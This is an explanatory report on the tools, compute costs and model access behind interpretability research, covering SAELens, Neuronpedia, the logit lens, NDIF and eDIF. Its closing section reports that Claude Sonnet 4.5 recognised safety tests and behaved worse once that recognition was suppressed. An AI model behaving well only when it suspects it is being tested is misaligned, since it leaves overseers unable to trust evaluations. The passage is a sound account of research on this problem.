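SAELens is a library for sparse autoencoders. Users can download a trained autoencoder or train their own, then generate a page for each feature showing the texts that activate it most. SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers. The library works with TransformerLens, NNsight and plain Hugging Face models, so a student can switch between them without retraining the autoencoder.

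Neuronpedia requires no programming. Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it as a game in which visitors explained what a model's internal units respond to. According to Neuronpedia's own history, players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This may be the clearest case of hobbyists producing interpretability data in bulk. Because the game served only one narrow research question, Lin replaced it in early 2024 with a service for researchers.

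A visitor can now look up a dictionary item, see which texts activate it, test it on a new sentence, and strengthen it to see how the model's answers change. The site also draws attribution graphs, which show some of the internal steps behind a particular output. In a well-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows items for Texas among the steps leading to "Austin". The software for making these graphs came out in May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the project to participants in the company's fellowship programme, working with the non-profit Decode Research.

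Visitors can search for items by description, or they can run a text through the model and see which items respond most strongly. The second method is safer because it avoids the labels that description searches rely on. A language model wrote many of these labels, and bad labels were one reason for the poor SAE results in *AxBench*. However, a strong response to one sentence is only a first clue to what an item means.

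### What the records of use measure

In autumn 2026 Neuronpedia listed 40 models and let users search 50 million dictionary items and other directions. Google made 18 of the models and Alibaba 12. The collection also included work by independent researchers, university groups and labs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind produced five of the site's nine featured releases, and Anthropic's fellows led two more. These figures don't measure how many people visit the site or what they learn, and many of the 50 million items have never been examined by a person.

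Downloads come closer to measuring use. DepScope, a service that monitors software packages, showed 19,350 downloads a week for *transformer-lens* at the end of April 2026. The number of downloads differs from the number of researchers for several reasons. A free online notebook usually reinstalls a library in each session, so one student can account for dozens of downloads, while a whole research group may share a single installation on a university cluster. Automated tests also install packages.

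Some downloads involve no user. Many organisations keep a copy of the entire Python package collection, and according to PyPI Stats, these copies add many downloads on days when a new version appears. DepScope's count came less than two weeks after TransformerLens 3.0, and the library had already reached version 3.1, so that week may not have been typical. Download figures also vary by service. According to *PyPI in the face*, a web page about these statistics, Pepy reports higher totals than PyPI Stats.

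Records for the other libraries are older or measure something else, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking the three libraries. NNsight had 2,970 downloads a month about eight months after its first release, according to its entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In September 2025, the same index listed pyvene with 800 stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) and 90 forks (copies that other people made to change the code).

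Citations undercount the use of these tools. Dumas, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, both cite TransformerLens by the URL of its code because it has no paper, and an index of academic papers can easily miss such references. Many users don't cite the tools at all. The best evidence that the tools matter is the work people have done with them, such as the tests that *AxBench* built on Neuronpedia's labels, although such examples favour successful projects.

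### The logit lens

Some of the methods built into this software began as forum posts. In August 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted "interpreting GPT: the logit lens" on LessWrong, a public forum where many people interested in AI risk write.

The method relies on the way a language model builds up its prediction. Each layer adds something to a running list of activations, and only the final list, h, goes into the prediction:

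p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the list to a standard size. U is a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying a row by the list gives that token's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same formula to the list after an earlier layer, which amounts to deleting everything later layers would add. It needs no training and almost no computing power.

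In an invented model with only two activations, two words and no rescaling, the score for "is" is the first activation and the score for "are" is the second. After "The keys to the cabinet", the activations at layer 8 are (2, 1), so the lens gives "is" a probability of 73%. Later layers add (−2, 3), so the final activations are (0, 4) and the model predicts "are" with a probability of 98%. The model appears to get the verb wrong at first and then correct it.

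That reading could be false. Suppose the later layers subtract 2 from the first activation whatever the sentence's subject. The 2 at layer 8 would then have nothing to do with this sentence, and without it the list is (0, 1), which already gives "are" a probability of 73%. The lens would be wrong about the middle layer because it decodes the list at every layer as if it were the last layer's.

In 2023 Nora Belrose of EleutherAI and colleagues published a correction, the tuned lens. It adjusts the list at each layer before applying the formula:

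pₗ = softmax(U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The table Aₗ can rotate or stretch the list at layer l, and bₗ shifts it. Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ, without changing the model, to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones over a large amount of text. In the invented model, the lens could learn the shift (−2, 0) and recover the preference for "are". For Pythia-1b, each layer's adjustment has about 4.2 million numbers to learn, far fewer than the model's billion weights. Belrose and colleagues tried the lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more reliable than the original, which gave implausible readings on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Ecosyste.ms' *tuned-lens* entry links to the public code.

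Because a tuned lens learns its correction from the model's final predictions, its output may reflect what later layers usually compute from a list, even if the model has not computed it yet. Probes have the same weakness. Neither lens shows what caused a prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite three critiques of the logit lens as a largely incomplete causal explanation, including one by Nanda and one that Wiegreffe co-wrote. The lens can show that "are" is ahead at layer 12, but patching is needed to find which component put it there.

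Researchers still adopted the original widely. The Charles University team used it to locate the signal of an injected concept in a Qwen model. nnterp includes it as a standard function and cites the LessWrong post. nnsight's current documentation demonstrates it in a few lines of code, with an error that a beginner might miss. The example is meant to decode a middle layer but selects the last one, so the "Paris" it prints is GPT-2's normal answer. Changing one number in the code makes it a working logit lens.

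### Publishing on a forum

As the logit lens suggests, forums let a writer without a known name, an institution or a paper publish an idea at once, and let readers try it the same day. The proposal to use sparse autoencoders also came in a forum post, this one on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective sister site of LessWrong. A conference would have taken months to review either idea and might well have rejected both as too preliminary.

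Criticism on these sites is also public and can be quick. Readers disputed parts of Stephen Casper's complaint directly beneath it, and one reader's question revealed that Distill articles were missing from *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. Academic reviewers often make such points in reports that only the authors and editors can read.

But nobody has to comment on a forum post, whereas a conference assigns reviewers to every paper. A technical post with an error may attract no reader able to find it. The tuned lens came about two and a half years after the logit lens. Academic reviewers might have asked for tests on more models sooner, though few large open-weight models were available in 2020.

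Readers also vote on posts, and popular ones become easier to find, which favours familiar names and fashionable subjects. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's publications often become the community's focus, and they list eleven follow-ups from 2024 to the company's first study of sparse autoencoders. Most of the controlled tests that found serious weaknesses in the method appeared in 2025. Forums probably added to the method's popularity, but voting can't fully explain it, because conferences accepted many of the same papers.

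Many academics never saw the forum posts, which was the worst failure. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Beginners in turn missed the academics' work, because popular guides often started their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. The main NLP conferences made things worse by restricting authors from posting papers publicly around the time of review, which put off people who were used to sharing results immediately. They dropped the policy in 2024.

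More of the work, including work on software, is now published in papers. TransformerLens could be cited only as a code repository, but NNsight's developers presented a paper on their library at ICLR in 2025, and Dumas wrote one on nnterp. Announcements still appear on blogs, and users get much of their practical help in chat groups. NNsight has a Discord server and its own forum, and its developers thank their Discord users in the paper. EleutherAI began as a Discord server and discusses research in public channels there. SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch* directs users to the Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability group on Slack. A beginner can get an answer from a library's author in these places within hours, but people outside the group are unlikely to find it, so the next beginner may have to ask again.

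Machine-written text puts a new strain on open forums because a language model can produce a plausible post in a minute, while a reader may need an hour to find out that its experiment doesn't work. Lin's announcement of interp-engine opens with a note that a person wrote it without using AI to generate or edit the text.

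## Computing power and the size of the models studied

The same few lines of code can patch a model with 1 billion or 400 billion parameters, if it fits in the available GPU memory. Researchers outside frontier labs mostly study small models, partly because of hardware, though at late-2026 prices hardware explains less of this than one might expect.

### Which models researchers choose

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined the models used in interpretability research up to 2024. They started with the 411 works cited in a survey of the field by Ferrando and others (2024). After excluding works that ran no experiments, appeared before 2019, or used only closed, custom or non-transformer models, they had 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model used and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since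 February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although stronger open models existed.

In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in the papers. In 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures depend on what one group of reviewers chose to cite. Some older models had no MMLU score, so the team estimated one from models of similar size. The 60.6% also includes a paper from March 2023, although its experiments probably began before Meta released the first Llama model that February. The team left out custom models, such as the addition network and the Othello model, and including them would have made the gap larger. The team had an interest in finding a gap, since it was building NDIF, a shared service for experiments on large models. Still, a tenfold difference is too big to result from these choices alone.

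The 40% threshold is now far out of date. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, answers about two thirds of MMLU questions correctly and needs no more memory than weaker models of the same size. A researcher could therefore have moved out of the 60.6% by running a newer model on the same GPU.

The closest newer counts cover fields wider or narrower than interpretability. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list the models in 74,029 papers on language processing from 2018 to June 2026. The median open-weight language model had 8 billion parameters, and models with 7 or 8 billion made up 44% of the uses. Of the papers with an open-weight model of known size, 23% included one with 70 billion parameters. Many of these papers only run a model and read its answers, which is easier than studying its activations,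 so interpretability papers probably use models no larger than these.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews interpretability research on syntax up to July 2025. In that research, 30% of the results came from BERT, a 2018 Google model with at most about 340 million parameters, and 58% came from BERT and its variants together. The review attributes this to BERT's early release, good performance and suitability for many questions, and does not mention cost.

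Researchers also use old models when hardware is no obstacle. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines studies that test what AI models can do, most of them in medicine or across several disciplines. Of 8,775 such papers from 2025, 174 explicitly used GPT-3.5 or GPT-3 as their main model, and several hundred more identified the model only as "ChatGPT". These models run on OpenAI's computers, so researchers could have used newer ones without extra equipment.

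Sometimes a small model is the better choice. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how attention heads handle words with several meanings, using Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers developed their method on the smallest model, then focused on the 410-million-parameter model, which did the task nearly as well as the largest. They used a Mac laptop and an Nvidia DGX-H200, a server with enough memory for any of these models, so memory did not force the choice. They also valued Pythia because EleutherAI had published copies saved throughout training, which few developers do.

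### What fits in memory

Most open-weight models use two bytes per parameter. The weights therefore take 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model and 810 GB for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. IntuitionLabs lists the H200 GPU with 141 GB of memory, 1 GB more than the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take. The prices below are for 28 November 2026 and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

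| Nvidia GPU | Memory | Price per hour | GPUs for 140 GB | GPUs for 810 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | $2.95 | 2 | 11 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $6.88 | 1, barely | 6 |
| B200 | 180 GB | $9.52 | 1 | 5 |
| B300 | 288 GB | $10.85 | 1 | 3 |

Activations also need memory. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8,192 activations per token in each, so storing one token's activations at every layer takes about 1.3 MB. A patching experiment on 32 short sentences needs only around 400 MB for activations, but storing them for a million tokens would take 1.3 terabytes, so people who train SAEs on large models usually compute the activations as they go or keep only one layer.

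Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the computer also has to store a gradient and running averages for each parameter. With common settings, the total is about 16 bytes per parameter. Fully fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 112 GB, though the same model runs comfortably on a 24 GB desktop card. LoRA avoids most of the extra memory use because it leaves the original weights fixed.

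Rounding each parameter to half a byte shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model to 35 GB. This is often acceptable for a chatbot, but it complicates interpretability research because the rounding changes the activations that the researcher wants to explain.

Some of the largest open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's full R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. This reduces computation much more than memory, since every parameter still has to be available. A research group may therefore have enough computing power to run such a model but not enough memory to hold it.

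### The GPUs academics had in 2024

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use. They recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth in April 2024, and about 60% were doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks. The common GPUs were the RTX 3090 (24 GB of memory), A6000 (48 GB) and A100 (80 GB). Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, then the newest type. The survey is small and by now mainly of historical interest.

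Four A100s have 320 GB of memory in total, so the better-equipped respondents could have run a 70-billion-parameter model. A 405-billion-parameter model would have needed eleven A100s, and so at least two machines working together, which 41% of respondents said their cluster did not support. One respondent called the lack of a connection between machines "a bummer for fitting any greater than 7B-parameter models". Others complained of waiting two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines.

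Renting could have solved some of these problems, but 85% had no budget for it. This was partly sensible, because a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But owning four GPUs is little help to a group that needs sixteen for a week.

Computing resources also varied widely between places. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. Dong and colleagues found that in 2025, countries with a ten-percentage-point higher share of papers using open-weight language models had, on average, a 31.6% higher GDP per person. The link with closed models was weaker, perhaps because using them requires no local hardware. Interpretability researchers can't avoid the need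 for hardware by using closed models, because paid interfaces to those models don't provide their activations.

### What $12,000 rents

MATS gave each fellow in its 12-week summer 2026 programme a compute budget of $12,000. At $2.95 an hour, this pays for 4,068 hours on an H100. A fellow could therefore run two H100s, the minimum for a 70-billion-parameter model, continuously for the whole programme.

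The 405-billion-parameter model needs a large machine, which providers usually rent out as a server of eight GPUs. Eight H200s cost about $55 an hour at the November price, so the budget would last nine days. That could be enough for a final check on a large model, but not for three months of working out what to test.

These estimates depend on the GPU rental price, which varies a lot. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an average of $2.74 an hour for actual rentals but a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. The fellow would get 4,380 hours at the first price and 3,399 at the second. The H200's price is less predictable. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, listed one version at $3.62 on 8 October, little more than half the November figure. The largest cloud companies charge even more.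 IntuitionLabs gave a range of roughly $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour in September.

Older GPUs cost less to rent. Mills listed the A100 at $1.35 an hour, at which $12,000 pays for four of them throughout the programme. Few of the academics surveyed in 2024 could use four for that long. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted price for GPUs released since 2024 rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for those released from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. These trends are rough because the mix of offers changes from month to month. Interpretability researchers can do most of their work on the older GPUs, so the rise in prices affects them less than it affects people who train large models.

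### From three cents to six million dollars

The table below lists invented but realistic experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the running times are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token to run a model and six to train it. They assume an H100 performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The patching time is based on the speed Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured on Llama 3.1 8B.

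| Experiment | Size | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 10,000 sentences of 20 tokens | 32 seconds | $0.03 |
| Patching | 100 sentence pairs, at 32 layers and 10 positions | 6 minutes | $0.27 |
| Steering | 20,000 answers of 200 tokens | 11 minutes | $0.52 |
| Fine-tuning | 6,000 examples of 300 tokens | 14 minutes | $0.71 |
| One sparse autoencoder | 16,384 items, 500 million tokens | 12 hours | $36 |
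| Cross-layer transcoder | 16,384 items per layer, 500 million tokens | 335 hours | $990 |
| Pretraining | 15 trillion tokens, as for Llama 3 | 2 million hours | $5.9 million |

The first four experiments cost so little that their order depends mainly on how many sentences or answers the researcher wants. Generating text is slower than the rule of thumb implies because the model produces one token at a time, so steering could easily cost several times as much as shown. In practice, idle GPU time costs more than any of these experiments. Renting an H100 for an eight-hour day costs about $24, even if the researcher spends the day looking for a bug.

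Costs rise sharply with sparse autoencoders because training them takes so much text. About nine tenths of the $36 pays for running the model to produce activations, and the rest pays for training the autoencoder. Training a second autoencoder on another layer at the same time would therefore add much less than $36.

A cross-layer transcoder is a larger relative of the SAE that can stand in for a model's neurons when researchers trace the steps behind an output. Barez and colleagues present it as a way to improve circuit analysis. It learns a dictionary for every layer, and each item can contribute to its own layer and to all later ones. With L layers, d activations per token and n items per layer, its size is:

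parameters = n × d × (L + L(L + 1)/2)

The first L in the brackets is for reading the activations, and the rest is for writing to the current and later layers. For 32 layers, 4,096 activations and 16,384 items, the total is 37.6 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the model it explains. At 16 bytes per parameter, training takes about 600 GB of memory, almost all that a server with eight H100s has. A fellow could pay for it out of a $12,000 budget, but a student with one GPU could not run it at this size, even with unlimited time. More efficient code can reduce these requirements, since most items are inactive for any given token.

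Outsiders can afford to pretrain models of an older design, but a modern 8-billion-parameter model is far beyond their budgets. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to repeat the training of several Pythia models, each of which saw 300 billion tokens. Pythia-1B originally took 64 GPUs three days. With better settings, four A100s could do it in 18 days and four H100s in eight days. At the November price, the H100 run costs about $2,300. The 2.8-billion-parameter model would take eight H100s 15 days and cost about $8,500, which would fit within the MATS budget if nothing went wrong. The next size up, 6.9 billion parameters, would cost about $18,000.

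Such estimates can be badly wrong if they assume that a GPU reaches its advertised top speed. Khandelwal and colleagues found them six times too optimistic for training with default settings. The table already allows for this by assuming 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a tenth of the H100's top speed. Failed runs, which every project has, are harder to allow for.

### One circuit in several sizes

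Outsiders' inability to afford large models matters much less if small models work the same way. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats the question of whether findings carry over between models as a sampling problem. Researchers want to make claims about language models in general but can only examine particular ones, and it is often unclear which other models a finding should apply to.

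The most encouraging evidence comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues' *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They traced the circuits for four tasks, including subject-verb agreement, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 points during training. A circuit was the smallest set of connections they found that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything else.

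The researchers looked most closely at sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. Given "John and Mary went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. A second set uses this to direct attention away from "John". A third set copies the remaining name into the prediction, while other heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

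To test whether other models did the same, Tigges and colleagues cut the link between one step and the next and measured how much performance fell. They divided this drop by the drop from cutting off everything that could feed into the later step, so a score of 70% means that the proposed link accounts for 70% of the effect. The scores were generally above 50% in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that determine the answer. They stayed fairly steady through training once the circuit had formed.

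The individual attention heads were much less stable. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, and the smallest model that could do the task lacked one type of head that the others used. Studying a small model can therefore show researchers what procedure to look for in a larger one, but not which heads carry it out.

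This result may not hold for other tasks or models. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they expect that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. All the Pythia models share one design and learned from the same data, which makes similar circuits more likely. The team also left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit analysis because of the cost. Those two learned the name task more slowly than the mid-sized models, so they are the most likely to have solved it differently.

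Findings about the shape of a circuit seem to transfer less well. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three circuits in six models and finds that the type of attention matters more than the number of parameters. Pythia uses the older type, in which each attention head has its own record of earlier words. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one record to save memory. In the models with shared records, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads broke the behaviour cleanly. In models of similar size with separate records, the circuits were spread out, changed with the input and were hard to disable.

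Someone who had studied only Pythia might therefore expect circuits in newer models to be more diffuse than they are. With only six models, it is hard to separate the effect of attention from the effects of other differences between model families, such as training data. If the finding holds, some large modern models may be easier to study than small old ones, and a student choosing a model should consider its design as well as its size.

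Methods that work on small models can also fail to transfer to larger ones. In the University of Bristol's tests, automatic description scores were less reliable on the largest model than on the smallest, so a team that had validated them only on the smallest would have trusted them too much on the largest.

In image recognition models, size made little difference to how easily people could understand single units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. With natural images as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing, and did much worse when the choice was harder. The newest designs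 scored slightly below GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. The study needed over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people, so its main constraint was paying participants rather than renting GPUs.

A project can start on a small model and move to larger ones later, though some researchers argue against studying very small models at all. Running a finished experiment on a few larger models usually takes little time compared with the months spent designing it. *Start Making Sense(s)*, for example, studied two small models in detail and checked the attention heads in the final checkpoint of every Pythia model. The largest Pythia model takes up 24 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single A100.

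## Access to model internals

Funding for GPUs would not give outside researchers access to the internals of the strongest models. A group that could rent a hundred H200s still couldn't patch an activation in Claude, because Claude is a closed model. Shared research computers have partly relieved the shortage of hardware, but access to internals depends on what developers choose to release.

### What each level of access allows

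The table shows what a researcher could do with the cabinet sentences at each level of access.

| Access | Experiments it allows | With the cabinet sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | Tests of behaviour | Count how often the model continues with "are" |
| Output probabilities | Exact comparison of possible answers | Calculate G, the model's preference for "is" over "are" |
| Reading activations | Probes, sparse autoencoders | Test whether "plural" is still readable at "cabinet" |
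| Changing activations | Patching, steering | Overwrite "key" with "keys" |
| Weights | Any kind of fine-tuning or editing | Delete the neurons that handle agreement and retrain the rest |
| Training checkpoints | Studies of how a mechanism forms | Find when one attention head takes over from another |
| Training data | Tracing behaviour to its source | Count how often the model saw "keys" followed by "are" |

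Researchers don't always gain these levels of access in this order. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface without having its weights. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) also point out that a researcher can change activations without seeing them. A researcher can switch off part of a model and watch the effect, or train a probe on activations that never leave the server. A company could therefore permit some interpretability experiments while keeping most of the model's weights and activations private.

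Small effects are much easier to measure with access to a model's output probabilities than with its text alone. In the introspection experiment at Charles University, an injected concept raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. A researcher who can see the probabilities can measure this with one run with the injection and one without. With text alone, a researcher would need about 39,000 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

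Asking a model questions is a poor substitute for reading its probabilities. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of testing grammar. The most reliable test compares the probabilities the model assigns to a grammatical sentence and a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. Showing the model both and asking which is correct also tests whether it can answer questions about language, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Some paid interfaces return the probabilities of the words the model wrote, but the grammar test needs probabilities for words the user chooses. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that provides them.

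They conclude that closed models are unsuitable for mechanistic interpretability and for most other research that aims to generalise about a model. A company can change a model without notice or retire it. A chat product may also add hidden instructions, filters or a web search, so an odd answer may not come from the language model itself. They make an exception for existence proofs, where one convincing case is enough. The discovery of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o is a good example.

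Researchers sometimes need training data as well as weights. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that it is hard to interpret a worrying behaviour in a model whose training data are secret. The model may have copied the behaviour from its data, or it may have generalised in a way nobody intended. Probes and patching can show how the model produces the behaviour, but researchers can't easily use them to determine which explanation is right.

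### How NDIF runs an experiment

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), developed at Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs so that researchers who lack the hardware to run them can experiment on them over the internet.

Suppose a student wants to patch "keys" into "key" in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The student writes the experiment in NNsight on a laptop and adds a setting that sends it to NDIF. The laptop downloads an outline of the model, which gives the shape of every layer but none of the weights. This is enough to catch some mistakes before sending the experiment, such as asking for an activation that doesn't exist. The outline comes from Hugging Face, so the student can't submit the experiment unless the model's developer has approved them.

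NNsight then records the code as a graph of operations, called an intervention graph. This graph reads the activations at "keys" in one layer, writes them over those at "key", reads the final scores for "is" and "are", and subtracts one from the other. The student marks only the difference to be saved. Both sentences can go in a single request, so the student doesn't have to download the activations from the first run and upload them again.

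NDIF's server puts the graph in a queue for the right model. A very large model is split across several GPUs, so the server sends each one a copy of the graph. When the graph uses a value that is split across GPUs, the system assembles the value, applies the change and splits it again. The student's changes affect only that run and don't alter the shared weights. The laptop then downloads one number of about four bytes instead of megabytes of activations.

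The graph also makes sharing safer. Anthropic's Garcon lets researchers run arbitrary code on a model, so each user needs a separate copy. NDIF accepts only a defined set of operations, which lets many people share one copy. Ten groups running separate copies of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 60 H200s, while a single shared copy needs six.

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, experiments on the same model ran one after another, so users had to wait their turn. When they simulated up to 100 people using an 8-billion-parameter model at once, the typical response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. On the 70-billion-parameter model, where a batch of patching takes about two seconds, someone behind 20 others would wait around 40 seconds, which is still much better than waiting days for a GPU on a university cluster.

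The team also compared NDIF with running the same experiment on a university's own cluster:

| Llama 3.1 70B | Own cluster | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model ready | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Patching one batch of 32 sentences | 2.0 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

NDIF is far quicker for a single batch because the model is already loaded. But the cluster is slightly faster at the patching itself, so it would overtake NDIF after roughly 110 batches in one session. For a student running a long experiment, not needing the GPUs is therefore a better reason to use NDIF than speed.

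### What NDIF offers in 2026

NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the service as free and ready to use, running on H200 and A40 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. An unofficial copy of NDIF's home page from June 2026 lists one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each. It also lists the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's full R1 as "warm", which presumably means the service loads them on request.

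Memory limits seem to be the reason. The H200 server has 1,128 GB of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB and R1, which DeepSeek released at one byte per parameter, takes 671 GB, so the server can hold either model but not both. NDIF, a national service for studying the largest open models, can therefore keep only one of these two ready at a time, unless it spreads a model over the slower A40s. It also lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and lets users request other models, including training checkpoints.

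It is a little unclear who may use NDIF. According to *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computers are limited to educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. But NDIF's *Get Started* describes all the models as open for public use and offers a free key to anyone who registers. An unaffiliated hobbyist in the United States would probably get access, while one abroad might need an American collaborator. People who don't write code can run experiments in a browser with Workbench.

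There is little public evidence of how much research the service has made possible. In June, its home page reported more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, but many NNsight users run the library on their own machines. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026), a progress report on a wider American programme that gives researchers computing time, still describes NDIF in the future tense. That programme has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, in subjects from crop pests to cancer treatment.

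### The European pilot

A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany built a European counterpart, eDIF, and tested it between 12 May and 25 June 2025. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) report in *eDIF* that 29 researchers applied and 16, from seven countries, took part. The server had eight RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB each. It mainly hosted GPT-2 small and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

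Use grew slowly and then jumped to over 700 requests in one day near the end of the six-week pilot. Activation patching and the logit lens were among the most popular methods. Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the largest one, which is surprising because the organisers had selected participants partly for their need for heavy computing. This is some of the best evidence that hardware alone doesn't explain the preference for small models. It isn't conclusive, because the pilot was short and models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed.

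Participants gave the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and everyone who answered wanted to keep using it. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people gave feedback. The percentages they report, such as 83.3% and 33%, are consistent with six respondents, which would leave the views of the other ten participants largely unknown.

Downloading activations from a remote model could take up to 30 minutes, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a sparse autoencoder on them at home. Users asked for a way to train dictionaries on the server instead. The server also wasted memory because two models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 small, which needs about a quarter of a gigabyte, occupied a whole 48 GB card.

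The team also tried the software on a cluster at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg with eight AMD GPUs of 192 GB each. Most of the code worked after small changes. Scheduling was a harder problem, because GPUs on university clusters are allocated for a fixed time, while a service like NDIF has to run continuously. European universities may therefore have enough GPUs for a larger eDIF but be unable to run one without setting some aside permanently. After the pilot, the partners agreed to keep the Ansbach server running for selected users and were negotiating for a cluster of H200 GPUs.

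### Relying on other people's releases

NDIF and eDIF can host only models that someone has released. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) recorded that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models. Google DeepMind and xAI had published the weights of weaker models (Gemma 3 and Grok-1), and for OpenAI it listed a fine-tuning interface instead. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20B the next month. None of these companies has to keep releasing models, and if two or three stopped, outsiders would be left studying ageing ones. Companies can't take a released model back from people who already have it, though, so Michaelov and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to keep their own copies where the licence allows.

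Fully open models come with training data, training code and checkpoints as well as weights. Michaelov and colleagues name three such families, Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM from Hugging Face. These models are suited to studying how models learn. The study that followed agreement through Pythia-1b's training would have been impossible with Llama, because Meta released only the finished weights. But fully open models are less capable than the best open-weight ones, so researchers often have to choose between having a model's training history and studying an ability that only a stronger model has.

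Labs also release research materials, such as the sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. In December 2025 the company released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Such releases steer research towards the lab's own models. Researchers who use them also inherit the lab's choices, including some they may not know about. For example, every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope used the same random seed.

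### An experiment that only insiders could run

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, shows what researchers can learn from access to model internals that outsiders lack. The model often recognised safety tests as tests and said so. This made its good behaviour hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently with real users. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's activations associated with this suspicion and suppressed them. In some tests the model then behaved worse, which suggests that recognising the test had contributed to its good results. The researchers could also compare versions of the model from different points in its training.

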